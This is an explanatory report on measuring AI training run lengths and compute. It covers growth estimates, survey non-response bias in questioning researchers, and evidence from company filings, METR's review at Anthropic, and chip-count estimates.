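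The extra reinforcement learning lengthened training by 38% but added only about 8% to the chip-hours, because it ran on 224 GPUs instead of 1,024. A training run can therefore be much longer without using much more compute.

Earlier post-training methods also left gaps in training. For each of Llama 3's six rounds of post-training, Meta collected new human judgements of the latest models' answers. The time from the first training step to the finished model includes the weeks when people were writing and rating text, which more hardware would not have shortened.

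### How fast run lengths have grown

All the published estimates of growth rely on mixed records like these. They also disagree with one another.

| Sample | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, without fine-tuned ones | Since 2010 | 1.2-fold |
| Frontier models | Since 2018 | 1.53-fold (80% interval 1.37 to 1.71) |
| 38 frontier language models | Since 2020 | 1.4-fold (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5) |
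| 95 past training runs | Up to 2023 | No average trend |

Over five years, runs become 2.5 times as long if their length grows 1.2-fold a year, and 5.4 times as long if it grows 1.4-fold a year.

Epoch AI based the estimate of 1.4 on 38 language models that had a recorded training time and were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date, then refitted it to randomly redrawn samples to get the interval. Epoch AI used a similar method for the estimate of 1.53, but with a sample that began two years earlier and was not limited to language models. The two intervals overlap, so these estimates don't really conflict.

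The lower figure of 1.2 comes from a much broader group of 185 notable models that Epoch AI lists. Sorting them by publication date shows when the growth happened.

| Published | Models | Median training time |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | 20 | 3 days |
| 2014–2016 | 20 | 2.3 days |
| 2017–2019 | 36 | 5.5 days |
| 2020–2022 | 68 | 14 days |
| 2023 to July 2025 | 41 | 28 days |

Median run length barely moved for the first seven years, then rose quickly. An estimate of growth since 2010 averages in the flat years, so it is lower than one that starts in 2018 or 2020. An Epoch AI staff member later commented under *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* that run lengths among notable models had grown by around 30% a year over the past decade, which also fits this pattern.

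Run length also varies with model size. Among the 41 most recent models, the 12 that used at least 10^24 FLOP had a median training time of 91 days, compared with 24 days for the other 29. Notable models still include small projects that finish in hours or less, such as a drone-racing system from Intel Labs that trained for under an hour. Frontier runs lengthened from 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020 to about three months for Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3.

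The sample of 95 comes from *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a 2023 post that tested Epoch AI's theory of how long a run is worth continuing. The post probably found no average trend partly because it came too early to include most of the three-month runs, and because a sample of many kinds of project would have included plenty of short ones.

Rounding adds little error to any of these estimates. Nine of the 185 models have a training time of exactly 30 days, compared with one at 29 days and one at 31. Some developers evidently reported "a month", which is off by a few days at most.

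Mixed definitions could distort the estimated growth in training time more, but only if the mixture changed over time. Suppose the entries from 2020 gave computing time, those from 2025 gave elapsed time, and the two always differed as much as they did for OPT-175B (33 days of computing over 63 elapsed days). The change of definition alone would then look like 1.14-fold growth a year, and measured growth of 1.4-fold a year would really be about 1.23-fold. With the smaller losses of time that Meta reported for Llama 3, the false growth would be only about 2% a year. Nobody has shown that developers changed what they report in this way. Checking would require going back to the source of each of the 38 training times and noting what the developer counted.

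A single entry can also affect the estimated trend. OpenAI Five used enough compute to be among the largest models of 2019, so it may well be in the sample that starts in 2018. If so, its 296 days would make early runs look long and growth look slower. Entering 180 days instead would raise the growth estimate slightly.

Missing entries also affect growth estimates. By the hardware formula, the growth rates of chip speed, number of chips, training time and utilisation should multiply to the growth rate of compute. In Epoch AI's analysis, the first three multiply to about 3.6-fold a year, while recorded compute grew 4.2-fold. Epoch AI attributes the gap to each field being blank for different models. When it used only models with all three fields, the difference was no longer statistically significant. It also left out a small rise in utilisation, which would close part of the gap.

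Epoch AI's list of training times ends in July 2025, so it omits the models of 2026, many of which had far more reinforcement learning. The estimate of 1.2 also excludes models fine-tuned from a base model. If developers keep releasing new versions by further training public models, as the Olmo team did, the estimate will exclude a growing share of new models, however long they took to train.

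## What happens when researchers are asked: non-response and refusal

Much of the missing information is still in someone's logs or memory. Most of the first authors in Hao and colleagues' survey could supply GPU-hours that their papers had left out, but they had volunteered to take part. Most researchers who get an unexpected email asking about their work never reply, and the people who know most about the largest training runs are often not free to answer.

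### How survey researchers count answers

Survey researchers have standard terms for the ways a request can fail, usually taken from *Standard Definitions* (2023), published by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). It divides a sample into four groups: people who completed the questionnaire, eligible people who did not, people whose eligibility is unknown, and ineligible people.

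A non-contact is an eligible person the survey team never reached. A refusal is someone they reached who declined, and AAPOR normally counts a questionnaire returned blank as a refusal too. Some people answer only some of the questions, so the survey team needs to decide in advance how many answers are enough. In one of AAPOR's example rules, someone who answers 50 to 80% of the questions counts as a partial response, and anyone who answers fewer is a break-off, which is a kind of refusal.

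The response rate is the number of completed questionnaires divided by the number of eligible people in the sample. AAPOR defines six versions, which differ in whether partial answers count and in how they treat people whose eligibility is unknown. Suppose researchers email 1,000 authors: 120 complete the questionnaire, 30 answer part of it, 50 decline, 700 never reply, and 100 have addresses that no longer work. The strictest response rate is 12%. Counting partial answers raises it to 15%. Also leaving out the dead addresses, on the assumption that those people have left the field, raises it to 16.7%. The cooperation rate is the share of people known to have been reached who answered at least part of the questionnaire, which here is 150 of 200, or 75%.

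Email makes refusals hard to count. The recipient may have ignored an unanswered message, or it may have gone to a spam filter or an unused inbox. In the example, 50 people declined, so the refusal rate is at least 5%. It would be 75% if everyone who didn't reply had read the message and chosen not to answer.

### When a low response rate biases the result

A low response rate leaves researchers with fewer answers, but it biases the result only if the people who answer differ from the others on the matter in question. Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, use a standard definition of the bias for a simple random sample, which amounts to:

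bias = covariance of answer and chance of responding ÷ average chance of responding

The covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. If people with long training runs are as likely to reply as people with short ones, the covariance and the bias are both zero, however few people reply.

Suppose half of all researchers have trained a model for more than a month. If 15% of them respond to a survey and 15% of the other researchers do too, half the respondents will correctly report a long run. If 5% of those with long runs respond and 25% of the others do, the response rate is still 15%, but only 17% of respondents will report a long run. The estimate can be wrong even when the response rate is high. If 50% of the first group and 90% of the second respond, the overall rate is 70%, but only 36% of respondents will report a long run.

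Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, compiled 59 studies that could measure non-response bias, for example by matching the sample to administrative records or by following up with people who had not answered at first. According to the US National Academies, they found very little correlation between a survey's non-response rate and its bias. But Cornesse and Bosnjak (2018), in *Is there an association between survey characteristics and representativeness?*, found in a later set of 69 papers that surveys with higher response rates tended to be less biased.

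Jabkowski and colleagues looked at 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020. Response rates fell over that time, but bias did not increase. Their measure of bias relied on the respondents' sex, which is easy to check but has little to do with whether people have something to hide. All the surveys used carefully drawn random samples of the general public. The findings are a good reason not to dismiss a survey for its response rate alone, but they are much weaker evidence that a survey of AI developers about their training runs would be unbiased.

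### The worst case

Researchers can work out how wrong a survey result could be without assuming anything about the people who did not answer. Suppose 15% of a sample respond and 20% of those respondents say yes to a question. Their yes answers make up 15% × 20% = 3% of the whole sample. The true share is therefore between 3%, if everyone else would have said no, and 3% + 85% = 88%, if everyone else would have said yes.

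| Response rate | Lowest possible share of yes | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3% | 88% |
| 40% | 8% | 68% |
| 60% | 12% | 52% |
| 90% | 18% | 28% |

The gap between the two limits equals the non-response rate, so sending more invitations doesn't narrow it. If 20% of 3,000 respondents give a particular answer, the margin of sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points, but at a 15% response rate the limits are still 3% and 88%.

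Few people would find either extreme plausible. Someone might assume instead that non-respondents would say yes at least half as often as respondents and at most twice as often, or between 10% and 40% of the time. Under that assumption, the true share lies between 11.5% and 37%. Most of the narrowing comes from the assumption, so a reader who doubts it is left with the wider range.

Worst-case limits are less useful for quantities such as run length and compute than for shares. These quantities have no fixed maximum, whereas a share can't exceed 100%, so a single missing answer removes the upper limit on their average. The median still has an upper limit as long as more than half the sample responds.

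### Surveys of computing and research practice

In mid-2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed US researchers about their use of compute. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that CSET collected the email addresses of 27,172 people at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. To reach people who publish less, it added 3,894 industry researchers found through LinkedIn. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses.

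Gelles and colleagues don't give a response rate. The 533 answers would be a rate of 1.7% if CSET wrote to everyone on its list, and higher if it wrote only to a sample.

CSET asked respondents about their most significant and most compute-intensive projects of the previous five years. Of the respondents, 90% rated specialised knowledge or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. Academics had spent less money on compute than industry researchers but reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours.

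The similarity in GPU-hours between academic and industry researchers may not be real. Gelles and colleagues concede that academics may have used cheaper, slower chips. Non-response may also have contributed. In the survey, 332 people gave GPU-hours and 261 gave a cost, while 18% of industry researchers and 9% of academics gave neither. If these percentages refer to the complete responses, they are about 22 of 120 people in industry and 25 of 274 in academia, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Some of the 22 may not have known the figure. But if the heaviest users in industry tended to skip the question, the remaining answers would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

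CSET concluded that governments can't treat compute as an all-purpose way to promote AI progress. That conclusion is reasonable for the typical researcher, and only a large bias would erase the gap between 90% and 52%. The survey is weak evidence about the few people who train the largest models, and Gelles and colleagues say their samples of the heaviest users were too small for strong conclusions.

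Other researchers can't reanalyse the answers, because CSET withheld the raw data under the rules of its ethics board. CSET published the questionnaire, the analysis code and a shuffled portion of the data that shows only the format. It also collected 47 answers by circulating the survey through professional networks. It left these out of the main analysis and reports that including them doesn't change the core results.

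For *Counting Carbon*, Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023) sampled 500 papers published between 2012 and 2021 on five tasks, such as image classification and machine translation. They wrote to each paper's first author to ask which hardware the team had used, where it was, and how long training took. After several reminders, they had details for 77 papers, a response rate of 15.4%.

Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia write that only 15% of authors were willing to share the information, but a missing reply doesn't show that an author was unwilling. Some of the papers were about ten years old, and first authors are often doctoral students whose university email addresses stop working after graduation. Some other authors had probably lost the records.

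The training times that Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia collected range from 15 minutes to more than 400,000 hours, with a median of 72 hours. These are total GPU-hours, which are suitable for estimating carbon emissions but don't show how long a run lasted. The largest entry is about a ninth of the 3.5 million GPU-hours they cite for GPT-3.

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed academics about their computing resources. They advertised the survey for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and 50 researchers at 35 institutions answered. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so there is no response rate. AAPOR considers response rates close to meaningless for samples that people join by choice.

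The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 10% had access to the H100, then NVIDIA's newest data-centre chip. These figures are plausible for ordinary academic computing, but people who feel short of chips have more reason to answer a survey about it. The share of respondents who were not satisfied with their computing clusters, two-thirds, may therefore be too high.

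Answers can also be wrong. One respondent wrote that Swiss universities would soon share 1,000 H100s. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the number was 10,000, but they could check it only because the respondent had named a public project.

An earlier survey of language-processing researchers, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), found a similar shortage and very unequal access to GPUs. Of its respondents, 62% had access to fewer than eight GPUs, and 2.2% had access to 1,000 or more. A general survey of AI researchers is therefore likely to get responses from only a handful of people who have worked on very large training runs.

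*Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* (Bouthillier and Varoquaux, 2020) avoided sensitive subjects. It asked researchers with papers at these two leading conferences a few quantitative questions, such as how they chose a model's settings and how many datasets they tested it on. Researchers can usually recall or look up these facts, and many papers report them anyway. The survey is a good example of how to ask about methods, but it did not test whether researchers would be as forthcoming about compute.

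### Is 15% enough?

The most disputed response rate in the field comes from an opinion survey by AI Impacts, a research group that asked AI researchers about the future of the technology in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 (about 14%) answered. AI Impacts gives the rate as 15%, perhaps because it leaves out addresses that did not work.

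Critics of the survey argue that non-response bias becomes a concern at response rates below about 70%, and that nobody can rule it out at 15%. Medical journals such as *JAMA* and the *BMJ* generally expect response rates above 60 or 65%. The critics also suspect that respondents are more likely than other researchers to have heard of the survey before, and that they earn less, which would mean they are younger and more likely to be academics.

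The leader of the AI Impacts survey says in its *FAQ* that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and rates of around 10% are typical when researchers write to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. AI Impacts pays respondents, sends many reminders, and describes the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI have no special reason to take part. Higher payments may not help much, since the response rate did not rise, and if anything fell, when the organisers tried offering $100.

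Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, had a similar result with a different incentive. They offered one in ten respondents a $250 gift card, and 524 (17%) of the 3,030 researchers they emailed in 2019 answered at least part of the survey. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, also paid people to take part and recalls a response rate of under 5% among conference authors, but Gates was requesting interviews, which take more effort than a questionnaire.

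The 15% response rate is ordinary compared with other surveys, but that doesn't rule out bias. AI Impacts checked for bias more directly by looking up details of many people who had not answered. It found that women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia at 84% of it. Women were only about a tenth of those invited, so their lower participation can't have changed the results much.

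The survey's best-known result is a median probability of at least 5% that advanced AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe. If worried researchers had been more likely to respond and had pushed the number up, respondents who had thought little about the subject should have given a lower one. Their median was also 5%, which makes this suspected source of bias unlikely, though it can't show what people who ignored the invitation think.

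AI Impacts also uses a worst-case calculation for the 5% of people who started the survey and dropped out. Even if all of them had been the least worried respondents, the true median would be the answer now at the 47.5th percentile, which is still 5%. The same calculation for the 85% who never answered would allow any median, so the critics are right that nobody can rule out serious bias. But requiring a response rate of 60 or 70% assumes that the response rate is a good guide to bias, and the evidence for that is mixed. For a question on which AI Impacts has looked for bias in several ways and found little, answers from the 15% who responded are reasonable evidence of what researchers think.

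### Why compute is harder to ask about than opinion

Respondents to AI Impacts' survey answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, but that rate doesn't carry over to questions about compute. They were giving their own opinions, which they always know and are usually free to share. In CSET's survey, almost a fifth of industry researchers gave no figure for their compute.

According to AAPOR's *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025), which covers surveys of businesses and other organisations, a respondent needs the authority, capacity and motivation to answer. A researcher asked for a personal forecast automatically has the authority and capacity, but an engineer at an AI company who is asked about its training runs may lack all three.

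The most obvious obstacle is that researchers may lack the authority to answer. The length and size of a training run are the employer's information, and employees typically sign agreements not to disclose it. An engineer who reveals them risks a job and perhaps a lawsuit, and gains nothing. Employers keep these figures secret mainly because of competition, and their motive is strongest for the newest and largest runs. The people who know most about those runs are therefore the least free to discuss them. As a result, the answers are not missing at random, because whether a figure is missing depends partly on how large it is.

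Even willing respondents may be unable to answer. A company may keep cluster logs in one system and spending in another, so the person who knows how many days a run took doesn't know what it cost. AAPOR notes that a respondent in this position has to act as a survey manager, collecting answers from colleagues. An email to one researcher rarely prompts that much work. Small academic teams have fewer people to ask, but some kept no records.

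Motives also affect who replies. Gates thought that the low response rate had selected for "friendly, sociable people" who wanted to talk about their work, to help or to earn money, and who had time. Their opinions may be typical, but they are less likely to be the lead engineers of a large training run with a deadline. In organisations generally, senior people answer surveys less often than their juniors.

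Few researchers with large amounts of compute would appear in a survey even if they were as willing to respond as everyone else. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 researchers, of whom 22 have access to 1,000 or more GPUs, the same share as in the 2023 survey. If 15% of everyone responds, about three of those 22 will respond. If only 3% of the 22 respond because most are not allowed to, the expected number is less than one. The overall response rate would still be 14.7%, so nobody would notice the loss from that rate alone.

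AAPOR's guide for organisations also separates refusals by the intended respondent, who has the information, from refusals by someone else, such as a receptionist or, at an AI company, a press office. An AI survey should do the same. A refusal by someone else probably reflects company policy, so writing again to the same engineers won't help. The intended respondent may change their mind if the researchers offer better protection or a shorter questionnaire.

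Researchers who aren't free to publish a figure can sometimes still confirm it, as some did for OpenAI's 2018 analysis. OpenAI's staff were asking peers about particular systems, at a time when companies were less secretive, so a stranger with a questionnaire shouldn't expect the same success.

### Ways of getting better answers

Anonymity helps people who fear embarrassment or a colleague's disapproval. It helps much less with people bound by confidentiality agreements, which forbid disclosure even by anonymous respondents. Anonymity may also be hard to guarantee, because a respondent who reports a run of more than 10^26 FLOP can work for only a few companies, and adding the year or the type of chip could identify the model.

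Anonymous answers are also hard to check. An anonymous report of a 90-day run can't fill a gap in Epoch AI's database, because nobody knows which model it belongs to. A survey team can instead keep respondents' names private and publish only totals, as CSET did, but then everyone else has to trust the team's analysis. Anyone who emails researchers about run lengths, as one enquirer did in 2023, can offer confidentiality but not anonymity, because every reply shows the sender's address.

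Respondents disclose less when they choose a range than when they give an exact figure, and they can answer even if they remember only the rough size of a project. CSET let people choose a range of GPU-hours, and the second-highest ran from 50,001 to 500,000. Someone who takes the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, about 158,000, will be wrong by at most a factor of 3.2, which is close to the factor of three in Epoch AI's highest confidence label. Ranges lose the most precision at the top, where CSET's highest was "more than 500,000". That range would include both Llama 2 70B, which used 1.7 million GPU-hours, and the 54 days of Llama 3 pretraining that Meta analysed, which come to 21 million GPU-hours on 16,384 GPUs.

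Run lengths need much narrower ranges than compute because they vary far less. A range of 10 to 100 days would include both GPT-3's 15 days and Llama 3.1 405B's three months, and so would hide all the growth in frontier run lengths between 2020 and 2024. If run lengths grow 1.4-fold a year, they double in about two years, so ranges that each span a factor of two would show the change within a few years. However, such narrow ranges reveal more, and a cautious respondent may be as unwilling to choose one as to give an exact figure.

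Following up people who did not answer is the most direct test for bias, and it doesn't require reaching all of them. Suppose again that 150 of 1,000 researchers respond and 20% say yes. The organisers then pick 100 of the remaining 850 at random and try to reach them by phone, through colleagues or with a much shorter questionnaire. If 60 of the 100 answer and 24 say yes, the true share among the 100 is between 24 and 64%, depending on the 40 who did not answer. If the same range holds for all 850, the overall share is between 23 and 57%, compared with 3 to 88% before the follow-up.

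Those limits leave out the chance variation in picking 100 people, which would widen them somewhat. But the 60 additional answers narrow the range more than thousands of ordinary ones would, because they come from the group that the first round missed. The method depends on persuading most of the smaller sample to answer. Reminders alone may not be enough, since Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia sent several and still heard from only 15%. Persuasion also won't work on people whose employers forbid them to answer.

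Without a follow-up, researchers can use public facts to compare the people who answered with those who did not, as AI Impacts did with gender and education. For a compute survey, the obvious facts to compare are each person's employer and GPU count, as reported in their published papers. If people whose papers report many GPUs answered at half the rate of the others, the researchers would know that the survey underrepresents large projects and could give them more weight. AAPOR advises against counting information from other sources as survey answers, so figures taken from papers should not count towards the response rate.

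People may speak more freely about past runs. A company's rivals learn little from the length of a run that finished three years ago on chips it no longer uses, though a confidentiality agreement may still apply. CSET's five-year window also let people choose their largest project, whatever they were working on when surveyed. The answers are a poor guide to typical projects, and they mix periods in which runs had very different lengths. A questionnaire should therefore ask for the year of each run.

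Older runs are harder to ask about because people change jobs, lose access to logs and forget. Waiting a year or two before asking may be a reasonable compromise for academic projects. For the leading companies, it would still leave researchers without data on the newest runs, which forecasters and regulators most want to know about.

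## Records from financial filings, outside reviewers and regulators

Some records of AI companies' compute are available without asking their engineers. Publicly traded companies must publish their accounts, and Anthropic has let outside reviewers see internal data. Analysts estimate how many chips a company has from its electricity use or spending. The European Union and California also have reporting requirements for developers of the largest models. These sources cover the leading companies better than any survey, but most describe a whole company, so they rarely give the compute used in a single training run and almost never how long the run took.

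### Company accounts

In 2026 Anthropic publicly filed an S-1, the document that US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so its figures deserve more trust than an executive's remark in an interview. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion on serving customers.

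| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Tom's Hardware estimated the cost of free access and calculated the last row by subtraction. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that compute. Internal use includes employees running Claude for their own work, so even if the $5.93 billion is accurate, it's unclear how much of it went into training models.

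These dollar figures are also hard to convert into operations. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and gives no breakdown, so readers cannot apply the hardware formula with a single peak speed. It records the cost as capacity becomes available, whether or not the chips are in use. Prices also vary, because Anthropic pays more per unit for the short-term capacity it buys when demand exceeds its long-term contracts.

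The filing is more useful for checking leaked figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies on a press report that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025. The filing gives $2.33 billion for the first half, which would leave about $4.5 billion for the second. Spending would then have roughly doubled each half-year, reaching $8.95 billion in early 2026. This pattern is plausible for a steadily growing company, although the press report and the filing may count different costs.

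A second leaked figure is also fairly consistent with the filing. In its breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, or 60% of the $6.8 billion. The filing implies that training, research and internal use took at least 52% of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 66% a year later, so 60% for all of 2025 is about what one would expect.

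### Experiments and final runs

Companies use most of their research and development (R&D) compute for experiments, synthetic data and models that they never publish, rather than for the models they release. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, made it possible to estimate the proportion when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on R&D compute.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared companies' R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of their released models. They also included Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI, which did not come from a filing.

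| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The companies disclosed only their total spending, so Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs. They took each released model's compute from Epoch AI's database, or guessed a range where the database had no figure. They converted it into chip-hours with the hardware formula and an assumed utilisation, then multiplied by an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Because companies pay for a model's compute some months before releasing it, Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with the models released in a year that began three months later. They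 repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

The estimates depend heavily on a few of those inputs. More than 40% of MiniMax's estimated total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes any spending on Hailuo experiments. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix, a difference that could at least double the estimated cost of that stage. Z.ai's filing omits the cost of hardware the company owns, so its true share is probably somewhat lower than 12.3%.

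These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of operations, because chips doing experiments sit idle more often while engineers fix bugs or wait for results. If final runs take 10% of the spending at a utilisation of 0.3, and experiments take the other 90% at 0.1, final runs account for 25% of the operations. OpenAI's final runs, at 9.6% of its spending, would make up most of its operations only if the gap in utilisation were implausibly large.

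A database of released models misses most of the compute that companies use to develop AI. Epoch AI's training compute figure for a model can be correct and still cover only a tenth of the developer's R&D compute in the same period. Training compute and total R&D compute can also move in opposite directions, as they probably did at OpenAI with GPT-5.

Denain and Wu hoped that share offerings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would let them extend the comparison. Anthropic's filing provides the spending, at least roughly, but the company publishes no training compute for its models beyond its statement that most of those released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. That limit allows a rough calculation. On an H100, at a utilisation of 0.3, 10^26 FLOP would take about 94 million chip-hours:

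10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 × 3,600) = 9.4 × 10^7 chip-hours

At $2 an hour the run would cost about $190 million, or 3% of the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in six months. If the run was mostly reinforcement learning at a utilisation of 0.1, it would cost three times as much, or about 9%. Anthropic's chips and prices differ from those assumed here, and it may have trained several such models in the period. Still, most of the $5.93 billion probably went to things other than the final runs of released models, as at the other three companies.

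### METR's review at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has seen more of a leading developer's internal records than any other outside group that has reported publicly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's progress was accelerating and how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research. It published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

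Much of what METR saw is exactly what the public databases lack. thezvi quotes its summary of the data:

- training compute in many areas of the company's work
- the history of improvements in algorithms, data use and chip utilisation, for pretraining and for reinforcement learning
- benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released
- staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and analyses
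- about 15 interviews with key staff, on an agreed range of subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones

In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive even for METR. Two Anthropic researchers spent a great deal of time collecting and analyzing data for the project, so METR worked largely from records the company had assembled. METR could question these records and compare them with one another, which is more than any other outsider could do, but this was not an independent audit of the logs.

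METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence is that the growth rate of Anthropic's benchmark index rose 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae reports that METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

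METR was confident that the acceleration in capabilities did not come from faster growth in training compute. This finding concerns a change in the growth rate, not the size of Anthropic's runs. If training compute grew fourfold in each year before October 2025 and fourfold again in the year after, it can't explain why capabilities improved faster in the second period, even though the runs had become four times as large. The same would be true of steady twofold or tenfold growth, so the finding can't be used to fill in a compute figure or estimate Anthropic's growth rate.

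METR presumably had the growth rate, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's report. The full report was about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It removed the detailed description of the data and the analysis of possible bottlenecks, including whether compute for training or experiments might soon limit progress. METR could publish only its conclusion that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, and it added that its view had changed several times during the work.

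The agreement did protect METR's right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of information is missing. This is more informative than an empty database field, which doesn't show whether a figure is secret, lost or was never measured.

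Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check. His statement is further evidence that developers keep compute figures secret partly because of competition.

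Anyone with access to the released Claude models can check a small part of the work by running benchmarks on them and looking for a change in the trend. But the estimate of 1.9 also relies on internal models. Anthropic's earlier published estimate of 1.7 left out the newest of these, and thezvi thinks that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. The claim about compute is harder to test because no outsider has a sufficiently accurate series of compute figures for Claude.

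The review also shows that a database of released models can miss several training runs. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR listed three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022. The completion months are rare public information about the timing of secret runs, but they don't show when the runs started or how long they took.

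METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to ETV Bharat, METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration under way at the time. Few outsiders have been able to compare what a leading developer published with what it knew, and here the omissions affected the conclusion.

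These findings cover 11 weeks at one company, Anthropic, which chose to allow the review. METR takes no payment for such work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. It can't compel anyone to take part. No outside group has published a comparable account of compute at OpenAI or Google.

### Estimates of a company's chips

Analysts can estimate how many chips a company has from evidence that is hard to hide, such as the power capacity of data centres, chip makers' sales and cloud bills. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates for the leading developers. It gives them in H100 equivalents, which it calculates by adding up the peak speeds of all the chips, measured in an 8-bit number format, and dividing by the speed of one NVIDIA H100.

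| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Power capacity that OpenAI estimated |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips, times an estimated share |

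The OpenAI estimate has the firmest basis. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI adjusted this to 1,950 megawatts for the computing equipment, allowing for rounding and a small chance that the figure included cooling and other overheads. An H100 uses about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network, so that much power would run about 1.3 million H100s. Epoch AI raised the estimate to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. It assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix NVIDIA was selling at the time, after a delay for installation.

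Epoch AI then repeated the estimate using OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the hourly rental price of a chip, and got 1.64 million, which differs from the power-based estimate by 6%. For the end of 2024, the two methods differ by 32%, with 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. Because the methods use largely separate inputs, these differences give a fair idea of how much to trust either one alone.

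The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI started from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor and so hardly a neutral source, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth concentrated late in the year. It also had to guess how much of the power went to Trainium2, Amazon's own chip, which does less arithmetic per watt than NVIDIA's newest chips or Google's. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate of Anthropic's total compute by only 15%. Amazon's large data centre in Indiana, widely reported to be built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100 equivalents at the time, so a total of over a million is plausible.

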